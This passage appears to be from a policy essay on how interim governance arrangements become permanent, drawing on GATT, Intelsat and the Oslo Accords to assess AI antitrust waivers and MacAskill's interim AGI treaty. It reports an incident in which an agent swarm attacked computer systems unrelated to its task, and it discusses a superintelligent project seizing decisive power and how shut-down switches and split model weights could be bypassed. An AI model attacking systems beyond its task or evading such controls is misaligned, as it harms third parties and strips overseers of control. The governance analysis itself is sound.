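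An AI agreement also has to allow for newcomers, because a company or country that is unimportant when the agreement begins may be able to wreck it two years later. South Africa's cabinet rule gave a place to any party that passed a set size, without a new negotiation. An AI agreement could likewise admit any country that reached a stated level of computing power and accepted the limits, but a country might then build more data centers just to earn a seat.

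#### Limits on interim office-holders

Liberia's 2003 peace agreement barred the leaders and chief ministers of the interim government from running in the next election. Burkina Faso's 2014 charter had a similar rule. People who cannot stay in office have less reason to delay an election or bend its rules, although they may care less about what happens afterwards.

An interim AI body could have similar limits. It should not be able to extend its own mandate, as Nepal's first assembly did, or grant companies licenses that outlast it. If it let a developer train a model above the cap for safety research, the developer should not be allowed to sell that model once the cap ends. Otherwise the exception would have commercial value beyond the research, and companies would lobby for one.

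Such rules would restrain officials and inspectors much better than they would restrain the leading developer. Burhan did not need to win an election to stay in power. Sudan's civilians lacked control over the armed forces before the handover date. For AI, the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher propose could provide similar control, if governments built it while the leading developer still had reason to accept it.

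## How temporary arrangements become permanent

In 1842 the British prime minister, Robert Peel, introduced an income tax for three years to close a budget deficit. Parliament kept renewing it. In 1853 the chancellor, William Gladstone, announced a schedule that would end the tax by 1860, but the Crimean War soon followed and he raised it instead. The tax is still set to expire every April, and Parliament renews it each year.

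Sudan's transition ended because generals seized power before a handover, but Britain's income tax became permanent without any such event or a vote on whether it should. Calling an arrangement "interim", as China did in its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, does not prevent it from becoming permanent in this way.

### Why leaving gets harder with time

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson describes path dependence as a process in which each step in one direction makes it harder to change course. Pierson illustrates it with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the expected final share of red rises from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds 100 balls, another draw shifts the share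 by less than one percentage point.

Accidents matter most early in this process, when drafters write interim rules. They may choose a threshold or voting rule in a hurry because they expect someone to revisit it, and then find that later decisions build on it.

#### Investments that rely on the rules

People plan around a rule even when they know it is temporary. Peel used the income tax to pay for cuts in import duties, so a government that ended the tax would have had to restore the duties or find the money elsewhere.

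Suppose a better settlement would be worth 2 a year more than the interim arrangement. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, that gain is worth 20 in total. Switching at the start would mean a loss of 5, and the loss grows by 3 a year as people invest in the existing rules. After four years the loss would be 17 and switching would still be worthwhile, but after six it would be 23, which is more than the gain. The two-year delay makes the interim arrangement permanent, even though the better settlement is still worth 20 more.

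#### Beneficiaries who can block change

Some people gain from the interim arrangement itself, as the members of Nepal's first assembly did when each extension kept them in their seats. They are usually few and know exactly what they would lose if it ended. Those it harms may be numerous, with little at stake individually. Others may not exist yet, such as start-ups that were never founded because of a licensing rule, so they cannot lobby against it.

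#### The cost of reopening a bargain

Parties may leave a clause alone even when they agree it is bad, because changing it invites demands to change others. The United Nations Charter put a proposal for a conference to review the whole text on the General Assembly's agenda for 1955. The members have never held the conference, and the five countries that won permanent seats on the Security Council in 1945 still have them.

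#### No agreed successor

The Korean War armistice of 1953 was meant to last until the two sides reached a peaceful settlement. A conference in Geneva the next year failed to produce one, and the armistice stayed in force. For that to happen, each side only had to prefer the armistice to the peace terms the other side wanted, even if neither wanted the armistice to become permanent.

### Change under an unchanged name

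An arrangement can also keep its name while its effects change. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguish three ways this happens.

**Layering** means adding new rules alongside the old ones. The United States kept its public pension, Social Security, but added tax breaks for private retirement accounts, which now matter more to many richer workers.

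**Drift** occurs when rules stay the same while the world changes. The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025, while inflation cut its value by about a third. A fixed compute cap drifts in the same way when training methods improve.

**Conversion** means using existing rules for a new purpose. In 2001 Congress authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. In 2014 the Obama administration relied on that law to fight Islamic State. An extreme case for AI would be an international project that was set up to build AI as capable as people and then became a kind of world government.

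Mahoney and Thelen name a fourth type, displacement, in which new rules replace the old. They expect the type of change to depend on whether defenders of the old rules can block formal change and on how much discretion people have in applying those rules.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block change** | layering | drift |
| **Defenders cannot block change** | displacement | conversion |

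The scheme only partly fits a compute cap. A numerical cap leaves little room for interpretation, so under the scheme, a cap that one government could protect with a veto should attract layers of new rules. That would probably happen, but the cap would also drift, because developers can train better models with the same computing power without reinterpreting the rule.

### GATT: provisional for 47 years

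In October 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which cut tariffs and set rules for trade in goods. They expected it to become part of an International Trade Organization (ITO), whose charter would also cover employment, investment and cartels. But the charter was unfinished, and the American negotiators' authority to cut tariffs would run out in mid-1948. So eight countries, including the United States and Britain, began to apply the GATT provisionally on January 1, 1948.

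This was possible because governments had to follow most of the trade rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, which spared them a fight in their legislatures, and because they could leave on 60 days' notice.

More than 50 countries signed the charter of the International Trade Organization (ITO) in Havana in March 1948, but the US Congress never voted on it, and in December 1950 the Truman administration stopped seeking its approval. This left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) without a parent organization. The commission that governments had created to prepare for the ITO supplied the GATT's secretariat and formally employed its staff until the 1990s.

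Businesses invested in factories that depended on the lower tariffs. Reopening the agreement was risky because countries had exchanged tariff cuts, and any country that withdrew its cuts would face retaliation. A second attempt to create a small permanent organization failed in Congress in the 1950s. Members therefore added to the agreement, including a set of optional codes in 1979 on subsidies, dumping and other matters, which left different members with different obligations.

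Exporters of industrial goods and their customers gained a great deal. Average tariffs in the main trading countries fell from roughly 22% in 1947 to below 5% by the end of the century. Poorer countries that exported food and clothing gained much less. In 1955 the United States obtained a waiver, with no time limit, for its quotas on imported farm goods. In 1961 importing countries negotiated a "Short-Term Arrangement" to restrict cotton textiles for one year. Broader and longer arrangements replaced it, and the last of those quotas ended in 2005. The protection lasted more than 40 years because textile producers in rich countries had the power to block change, which garment workers in poor countries lacked.

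The GATT kept lowering tariffs until the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995, so it was durable in the sense used here. Its modest legal form may have protected it. American trade laws in the 1950s stated that they implied neither approval nor disapproval of the GATT, and Congress might well have rejected a more formal agreement. That modest form also left enforcement weak, since a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it.

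The United States and the European Community replaced the GATT, which had hardened, by leaving other countries no way to keep the status quo. Countries had to accept the new WTO agreements as a package, and both powers then left the old GATT. A country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Nearly every country joined, including developing countries that disliked the package's rules on patents.

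### The Basic Law: a choice after forty years

In July 1948 the American, British and French military governors told the leaders of the West German states to arrange for a constitution. The leaders worried that a western constitution would deepen the split with the Soviet zone, so they insisted on a provisional "Basic Law", written by delegates of the state parliaments and adopted without a referendum. The delegates passed it in May 1949 by 53 votes to 12.

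The final article of West Germany's Basic Law, Article 146, provided that the law would lapse on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people took effect. Article 23 let other parts of Germany join under the Basic Law, as the Saarland did in 1957. The Basic Law therefore set a condition for its own end but also let Germany reunify without meeting it.

After the Berlin Wall fell, both routes were open. In March 1990 East Germans gave the most votes to an alliance that favored quick accession. An assembly of opposition groups and old parties drafted a new East German constitution that spring, but the elected parliament set it aside. In August the parliament voted 294 to 62 to join West Germany under Article 23.

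Forty years of reliance on the Basic Law favored accession. The Federal Constitutional Court had interpreted it in thousands of cases, and West German politicians, courts and businesses did not want to start again. Time was also short, because the East German economy was failing, people were leaving for the west in large numbers, and nobody knew how long the Soviet Union would remain willing to accept unification.

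West Germans kept a system that had served them well, and East Germans obtained it within a year. Those who had hoped to found a common state on equal terms lost their chance. After unification, a commission considered changes and recommended fairly modest ones. Article 146 was reworded but kept, so a new constitution could in theory still replace the Basic Law.

The Basic Law is a weaker case of hardening than its reputation suggests. An elected parliament made a real decision in 1990, although the previous four decades had made keeping the Basic Law much easier than replacing it. It had also done its interim job of governing the west without ruling out unity, and the united Germany its makers wanted then kept it as its constitution.

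### The Israeli-Palestinian Interim Agreement

In September 1995 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed an interim agreement that gave an elected Palestinian authority limited self-rule. It divided the West Bank into three areas. The Palestinians would run civil affairs and security in Area A, but only civil affairs in Area B. Israel kept control of Area C but was to transfer most of it in stages. By 2000 Area A covered about 18% of the West Bank, and Area C still covered about 60%.

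The interim period under the Oslo Accords was to last five years and end in May 1999. Talks on the hardest questions, which were Jerusalem, refugees, settlements, borders and security, were to start by May 1996. The accords did not specify what would happen if the talks failed, so in practice the interim rules continued. A summit at Camp David in July 2000 ended without a deal, and a Palestinian uprising began that September. Large parts of the accords were still in operation 25 years after the interim period was due to end.

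Both sides came to rely on the interim arrangement. The Palestinian Authority grew to employ about 150,000 people, with foreign donors covering much of the cost. The number of Israeli settlers in the West Bank outside East Jerusalem rose from about 110,000 in 1993 to about 500,000 thirty years later. The agreement barred both sides from changing the territory's status before the final talks ended. Palestinians held that new settlement building broke this rule, Israel disagreed, and neither accepted a judge who could settle the dispute.

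The rules drifted too. The agreement set amounts of water for a five-year period, and the Palestinian population kept growing.

Israelis who opposed a Palestinian state gained from the delay, as did settlers, who might have had to move if a final border had been set. Israeli security officials valued cooperation with the Palestinian police. Palestinian leaders stayed in office. Mahmoud Abbas, elected president in 2005 for a four-year term, was still president two decades later. Among the clearest losers were Palestinians in Area C, where Israel rarely grants them building permits, and the many people on both sides who had expected peace.

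The agreement failed its stated purpose by hardening, but that does not mean it should have lapsed on time. Palestinian towns would still have needed police and schools in June 1999, and Israel and the Palestinians had not agreed on who else would provide them.

The three cases suggest that a temporary arrangement that becomes permanent does less harm when the people it harms can also change its rules. GATT members held seven more rounds of trade negotiations after the 1947 round that created the agreement, and German legislators have amended the Basic Law dozens of times. In the West Bank, Israel and the Palestinians could each veto improvements, and Israel controlled most of the land while they disagreed.

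### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision by AI companies to slow down could look like one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for reducing this legal obstacle.

Amodei's case starts from two developments in the summer of 2026. AI progress had sped up sharply, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because only now are models good enough to learn from.

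A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so Amodei wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The government could mediate or at least permit these talks by issuing what he calls a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably useful cooperation, such as joint safety testing. An article in Lawfare describes a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably do so too, which companies can hardly arrange without talking to each other.

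Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption. His view may have some merit. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate implies (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

#### Who would write the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, says a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest in the matter, but that interest is relevant because standards that suit the largest developers could ruin a smaller one that had no vote on them.

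Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A limit on every company's speed would tend to preserve their current order. The Trump administration made a harsher version of this complaint when it dismissed the AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

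Amodei asked for permission to hold conversations. Law360 reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. These are very different permissions, but the first could grow into the second by conversion, because "safety conversations" can be interpreted broadly and the companies would apply the phrase from day to day.

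An earlier exemption, for insurers, developed in much the same way. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law covered insurance. Congress responded in 1945 with a moratorium of about three years, after which antitrust law would apply only where the states did not regulate insurers. The states quickly passed regulations, so the exemption stayed. Congress removed most of it for health insurers in 2021, but other insurers kept it.

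#### The alternatives

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. They instead propose a structure for safety talks that would serve until "real leadership arrives in Washington". This would avoid giving companies a legal privilege that they could later defend. But people could disagree about whether real leadership has arrived, so a drafter would have to replace that end condition with an event that anyone can check, such as the opening of a federal AI regulator.

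Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One argued that agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance that is no longer useful, whereas Congress might write rules that new technology soon makes obsolete. Another said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

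Guidance is less likely than a statute to become permanent, but a new administration could withdraw it in a day. It also would not stop private lawsuits, because a Justice Department letter describes only what the department itself intends to do. And it would cover only American law. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), so companies there have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal.

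The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a middle way by letting the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and giving the participants a defense against antitrust suits. Officials run the meetings, and an agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement for medical supplies in 2020. An agreement needs the president's approval, however, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation.

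#### The consumer lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services filed a federal lawsuit in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, making paid subscriptions worth less. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

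*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint rests almost entirely on public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and it uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and Fortune adds that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

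The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was a binding deal to slow the industry down, and public agreement that it should slow down is not obviously such a deal. If they can prove it, good motives may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that the ban protected the public.

The case is less than three months old, and antitrust class actions usually take years. Before any trial, a judge has to decide whether the claim is legally sufficient and whether the four plaintiffs can represent other subscribers. The companies will probably have to choose how closely to cooperate long before a court rules on what is legal. The suit may already be affecting them, because a company that fears triple damages has a reason to put less in writing and to limit contact with its rivals' safety teams.

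### Safeguards, and what they cost

A waiver that ends on a fixed date can harden only if someone renews it, but it can collapse if no replacement is ready. Suppose a replacement has a 70% chance of being ready in time if the waiver ends on a fixed date, because the date puts pressure on Congress, and a 40% chance if the waiver continues automatically. Suppose also that a waiver that outlives its term has a 50% chance of hardening. The risk of collapse with a fixed date is then 30%, the same as the risk of hardening with automatic continuation (0.6 × 0.5).

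With those numbers, the drafters only need to decide which outcome would be worse. If the deadline raises the chance of a timely successor only to 55%, the risk of collapse becomes 45%, and a fixed date makes sense only if hardening would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as collapse. A capability jump raises the harm from collapse, because the arrangement would lapse when AI was changing fastest. But the jump may also raise the harm from hardening if it makes the companies inside the arrangement much more powerful.

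#### Naming the successor

The law that grants a waiver could name the regulator that will take over decisions about pace. This would give everyone something to prepare for and make delays in the handover easier to see. Amodei sketched principles for such legislation in November.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was drafted with a named successor, the International Trade Organization (ITO), but Congress ignored it. If the GATT had depended legally on the ITO, the tariff cuts would have ended when the ITO's charter failed. A waiver tied to a new regulator would have the same weakness, because the regulator's opponents could end both by denying it a budget. If the waiver instead continued until the regulator opened, the companies it covered would have a reason to keep the regulator unfunded. Naming an existing agency as a fallback would reduce both dangers, even if that agency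 were less suited to the job.

#### Taking powers away from interim office-holders

The companies that run the interim talks could lose their decision-making role when the term ends, and any standard they wrote could lapse unless the successor adopted it. The companies would then gain less from delay. Gomez's objection would also be somewhat weaker, because a small group's rules would expire with its authority.

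A strict version is dangerous if the successor is late. A Palestinian council that lost all its powers in May 1999 would have left its towns without a government. If AI standards lapsed on a set day, companies could drop even the ones that worked. People about to lose their positions may also leave early, so the talks could run out of expertise in their last months. It seems better to apply the ban to decision-makers and let evaluators and technical staff stay.

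#### A default that the beneficiaries dislike

If a waiver lapses without a successor, companies that cooperate risk antitrust suits again. A company that would rather race loses nothing from the lapse, and can help bring it about by objecting to every proposed successor.

The law could withdraw the companies' right to negotiate with each other at the end of the term but keep their last agreed limits in force until a regulator changes them. A leading company that liked those limits would still be content to wait, so the limits might also have to tighten for the largest developers. But a harsher default would make those developers less likely to join a voluntary arrangement.

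A harsh default worked at the end of the GATT because the United States and the European Community controlled access to markets that every other member wanted, and they moved together. They still took a risk. If enough countries had refused the new package, the old agreement would have lost its two largest members and the new one would have started without many of the countries it was meant to include. The US government could try something similar in AI by reserving federal contracts for companies that accept the successor arrangement's rules, but a company with enough private customers might decline.

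A waiver that lets companies talk to each other could expire on a short fixed date, with published minutes and seats for outsiders in the meantime, while any limit on training that came out of the talks stayed in force until a public authority replaced it. The defaults probably need to differ because companies that lose a waiver miss some useful meetings and can ask for another, whereas if a limit lapses, a developer may train a model that nobody can withdraw.

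## Intelsat and the proposal for an interim AGI treaty

The GATT stayed provisional for 47 years. Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, replaced its interim terms after eight and a half years, even though they favored the United States, its strongest member. William MacAskill has proposed a treaty modeled on Intelsat, under which the United States and its allies would develop advanced AI together and settle the lasting terms later. Whether this model would work for AI depends largely on why the United States agreed to give up its favorable terms in 1971.

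### An American majority

In the early 1960s the United States trailed the Soviet Union in the space race but led in communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from MacAskill's research organization, Washington wanted a quick success and a network that would reach developing countries. AT&T was planning its own system, which would probably have served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress therefore created Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees on its 15-member board, to set up a global system with other nations.

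The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreement on August 20, 1964. Each member's share of the costs and votes was based on its expected use of the satellites. Negotiators estimated use from long-distance telephone traffic, including American calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which gave the United States about 61% of the votes. New members could receive at most 17% in total, and every founder would give up votes in proportion, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Forethought reports the same minimum but puts the initial American share at 60.1%, which is too low to produce it.

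For important decisions, the United States also needed partners with 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, and Comsat managed the system for them.

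European governments had considered threatening to build a rival network, but they lacked the technology, and Comsat had ordered the first satellite before they signed. They obtained a commitment to renegotiate instead. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans wanted the second negotiation to come soon, and the Americans tried to delay it as long as they could.

The interim agreement set the procedure for the second negotiation. A committee of members had to recommend definitive arrangements by January 1, 1969. The United States then had to call a conference, and the members would aim to have the new terms in force by January 1, 1970. Those terms had to preserve the principle of a single global system, protect existing investments, and give every party a say in policy. The interim agreement would stay in force until the new one replaced it, so a late settlement would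 not interrupt telephone service but would prolong the American majority.

### The talks of 1969–1971

In its opening proposal of October 1967, the United States offered to limit any member to 50% of the votes and to require a two-thirds majority for all substantive decisions. Comsat would stay on as manager, though the members could vote to replace it. The committee delivered its report in December 1968, just before the deadline. Its members disagreed on many points, so the report set out the alternatives and recorded the level of support for each.

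The conference opened in Washington on February 24, 1969, when Intelsat had nearly 70 members. The list of papers from the *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969) suggests how widely members challenged the American position. Canada, West Germany and India jointly submitted proposals on management and voting, and Belgium and France submitted a paper on an international management body. Observers from the Soviet Union, Poland, Romania and Mongolia also spoke.

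After four weeks the delegates went home, planning to return on November 18, but the second conference did not begin until February 1970. Before then, a preparatory committee reduced the number of rival proposals. At the conference Japan and Australia offered a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. The final conference began in April 1971, and the delegates agreed on a text in May.

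Even then the United States could have kept the old terms by withholding its approval. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) could take effect only if two-thirds of the interim members approved it, and those members had to hold at least two-thirds of the investment. The United States held more than half, so the others could not meet the investment requirement without it. The agreement also had to take effect within 18 months of opening for signature, and it did so on February 12, 1973, eight days before the deadline.

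### What the United States gave up and what it kept

| | Interim terms, 1964 | American proposals, 1967–69 | Final terms, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American votes** | about 61%, never below 50.5% | at most 50% | at most 40% |
| **Management** | Comsat | Comsat, unless members voted to replace it | Comsat for six more years, then Intelsat's own staff |
| **Other satellites for international public traffic** | a single global system | none | allowed after consultation |
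| **Legal form** | joint venture | joint venture | organization with its own legal personality |

The United States made concessions on all four points. It lost its majority, but with 40% of the votes its governor could usually block a proposal alone, because decisions on the new Board of Governors normally needed two-thirds of the votes. However, a proposal also passed if all but three of the roughly 20 governors supported it, however few votes they had. Under this rule, the United States needed at least three allies to stop a proposal.

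Comsat lost the management of Intelsat gradually. A new Director General, answerable to the board, would take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat until its contract ended in 1979. A country that wanted a separate satellite for international calls had to consult the other members about interference and economic harm, but they could only make recommendations.

The United States kept the headquarters in Washington, the largest single vote and the right to separate military satellites. Intelsat would continue to buy from whoever offered the best combination of quality, price and delivery time, which probably suited American manufacturers.

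### Why it agreed

By 1971 the United States had most of what it wanted from Intelsat. It had steered the members towards geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations than the satellites AT&T had in mind. The network reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The main design choices had been made, so a voting majority mattered less to the United States than it had in 1964, especially since the members rarely used their votes against each other.

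The other members also had leverage. An international call needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled the stations on their territory. Countries had equal votes in the body that allocated radio frequencies. European governments were also developing their own satellites and could have moved some of their traffic to them if the Americans had refused to compromise.

It is hard to say how much each of these reasons mattered. But the United States was giving up its majority in a telephone network whose partners it still needed, and losing that majority did not threaten its security. Intelsat's interim arrangement was durable because it kept the network running until members replaced the arrangement, three years later than planned.

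### The argument for temporary rules

MacAskill's proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build it should have temporary rules. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever builds AGI has to decide what goals and instructions it will follow. Unless the project arranges otherwise, its governing board has the final say, and so controls the AGI and any later systems the project builds.
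2. If AI then improves fast enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The project gains a decisive advantage over everyone else and might, for example, automate nearly the whole economy or disarm other countries' armies.
3. The project is then a world government in practice, and the rules for running it are the constitution.
4. Designing a good world government for that situation is very hard today. People will do it better once they have thought about it for longer, with AGI to help them.
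5. The first rules should therefore be explicitly interim, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a certain number of years.

The second step is the most controversial, and Fearon, for one, would reject it. Forethought claims only that nobody can rule it out. The chance depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can achieve without outside help. Forethought also holds its recommendations weakly. It argues that this scenario makes temporary rules more attractive, and leaves other considerations aside.

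The fourth step seems right in general, for the same reason that it is risky to write a constitution just after a war. It is less clear that AGI would be a neutral adviser, because the board would control the systems giving the advice and could ensure favorable advice if it wanted to stay in power.

The voting rules Forethought proposes show why later revision would be useful. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because a country that could create digital citizens might otherwise outvote everyone else. But if populations change a great deal, fixed shares will become unfair, and someone will have to revise them.

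The last step depends on the unstated assumption that somebody will be able to insist on the renegotiation. But in the world described in the second step, nobody outside the project has the power to insist on anything.

### MacAskill's draft treaty

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's proposal and a plain-English draft treaty. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the main idea is to give other countries influence over "only a relatively small number of decisions" and let the United States run the project from day to day. MacAskill calls his support for such a project tentative, expects many of the details to be wrong, and does not plan to pursue the work further. He published it partly so that a developed proposal would be available if political opinion suddenly changed.

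Five of the nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join as an ordinary member. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Members would need its permission for any other training run above 10²⁷ calculations.

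Votes would follow ownership. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the training limit and do not attack members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get no votes.

#### How much the partners could block

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

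The draft treaty omits the second requirement, which could let the United States make major decisions alone, depending on what two-thirds means. If it means two-thirds of all ownership, the United States needs nearly 15 more percentage points, which is almost everything the other founders have. If it means two-thirds of the votes that countries can cast, the United States could have enough by itself, at least until other countries bought more. Before anyone buys part of the last 23%, countries own at most 77% of the project, and the American 52% is 67.5% of that. Major decisions include treaty amendments, so the United States could also cancel the renegotiation.

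This is probably an oversight in a draft that MacAskill describes as unfinished, and restoring the founders' vote would correct it. As the draft stands, the 52% figure is a poor measure of American control unless one also knows which shares carry votes.

#### The deadline

The founders would have to make definitive arrangements within five years after AGI is developed or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI arrived in 2043, they would have two years.

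The draft has no procedure like Intelsat's for reaching final terms. It doesn't require anyone to prepare a report or call a conference, sets no principles for the final terms, and doesn't say what happens if the talks fail. The United States would keep its majority if the interim rules continued, and if they lapsed it would be free to act alone, with half of the project's computing power on its territory. It could be content with either outcome, so it would be under little pressure to settle.

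A better default might copy Intelsat's result. If the members did not agree by the deadline, the American vote could fall automatically to 40%, and the other founders would receive the excess. This would give the United States a reason to negotiate on time, if the other founders could make it accept the reduction.

### Why a dominant project would reopen the terms

The commitment problem is most severe for an interim AGI treaty, because the parties would renegotiate after the event that could make one of them overwhelmingly strong. In 1964 the United States expected its lead to shrink, so it gave up some later influence in return for speed and early control. Forethought acknowledges that the country may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its dominance to grow.

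The United States might also be more willing to sign an interim treaty if it expected to be strong enough later to break its promise to renegotiate. Its agreement to a deadline would therefore be weak evidence that it would keep to that deadline.

There is some hope that members would accept smaller shares of the project's income if AGI made them much richer. Suppose that income grows tenfold, from 1 to 10. A country whose share falls from 52% to 40% then receives 4 instead of 5.2, but it received only 0.52 before. However, a country whose share of the votes falls from 52% to 40% can be outvoted on what a superintelligence does, and greater wealth does not compensate for that if it fears what the others would decide.

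An American government might also reopen the terms because it believed in sharing power, or because voters and courts expected it to keep its word. MacAskill favors a coalition of democracies partly because their leaders are less likely to want absolute power. But a promise due in five years will probably fall to a different president, and AGI could weaken the domestic checks on that president.

How well the clause works depends on how fast AI improves. If progress after AGI is slow, other countries will catch up or keep control of things the project needs, and the talks could resemble those of 1969–1971. But the project is then unlikely to become a world government, and that possibility was the main reason for the clause. If progress is very fast, the clause is badly needed but very hard for the partners to enforce. The clause would do the most good at intermediate speeds, where the project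 becomes powerful enough for its rules to matter greatly but its members can still hurt it by leaving.

### Whether the safeguards would survive a capability jump

MacAskill anticipates that the United States might seize the project's data centers after building AGI. His proposal includes two technical safeguards against this, though the draft treaty contains neither. He also places half of the computing power in other founding countries and gives several chip suppliers a seat.

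#### Shut-down switches

The leaders of all founding members would have access to switches that could turn off the project's data centers. Early on, this could strongly deter a government from seizing a data center, since it would gain little from chips it couldn't use.

The threat weakens as AGI becomes useful. If hospitals, banks and power grids in all nine countries depend on the project, a prime minister who turns it off also harms voters at home. The switches also work only on the hardware they are attached to. A government with physical control of a site might bypass them, and it could move the model to other data centers if it had a copy.

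#### Divided model weights

The project would therefore encrypt the model's weights, give each founder a part, and allow decryption only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible". A stored model is easier to protect than a running one. To answer questions or do research, a model has to run on chips, and whoever controls those chips may be able to copy it while it runs. Special hardware could make copying harder, but it would have to resist a government aided by superhuman AI.

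The United States could also train a replacement. If the project needed 100 days on all its computers to train its AGI, the half on American soil could repeat the run in 200 days. If training methods improved tenfold over the following year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for recent progress, that half could do it in 20 days. The contractor that knew the methods would probably be American too. Dividing the weights might therefore protect the partners for some months after AGI, but the talks could come five years after AGI.

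#### Chips and territory

The partners' most reliable leverage would be physical. Half of the project's computing power would be in their countries, where American officials could not simply take it over. The Netherlands could also stop supplying chip-printing machines.

In 1964 the United States needed its allies for ground stations but not for technology. It depends on them much more for AGI, and Forethought expects this to strengthen their bargaining position. But an embargo on new chips does little harm to a country that already has enough. Forethought notes that the dependence could end once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI or builds its own chip industry. AGI could speed up that industry's growth. Taiwan, the main chipmaker, would not be among the founders whose consent mattered.

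The partners therefore have most of their leverage before AGI, but the draft postpones the main bargain until afterwards. They could use that leverage earlier, as South Africa's minority parties did when they secured binding principles before an election they expected to lose. The founders could agree now that no final settlement may give one country a majority on major decisions or remove the partners' share of the computing power. The partners would still have to defend those principles later, but they would have negotiated them while they had more leverage.

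#### Loyalty built into the AI

The draft treaty calls for rules that would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If the AI refused to help a member break the treaty, that member would have to act without its most powerful tool. This safeguard could therefore become stronger as AI improves.

This is close to the foreclosure guarantee that Patell and Guest describe, and it has the same difficulties. The partners would also need a real veto over changes to the model's instructions, which the draft's voting rule may not give them.

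### Who decides that AGI has arrived

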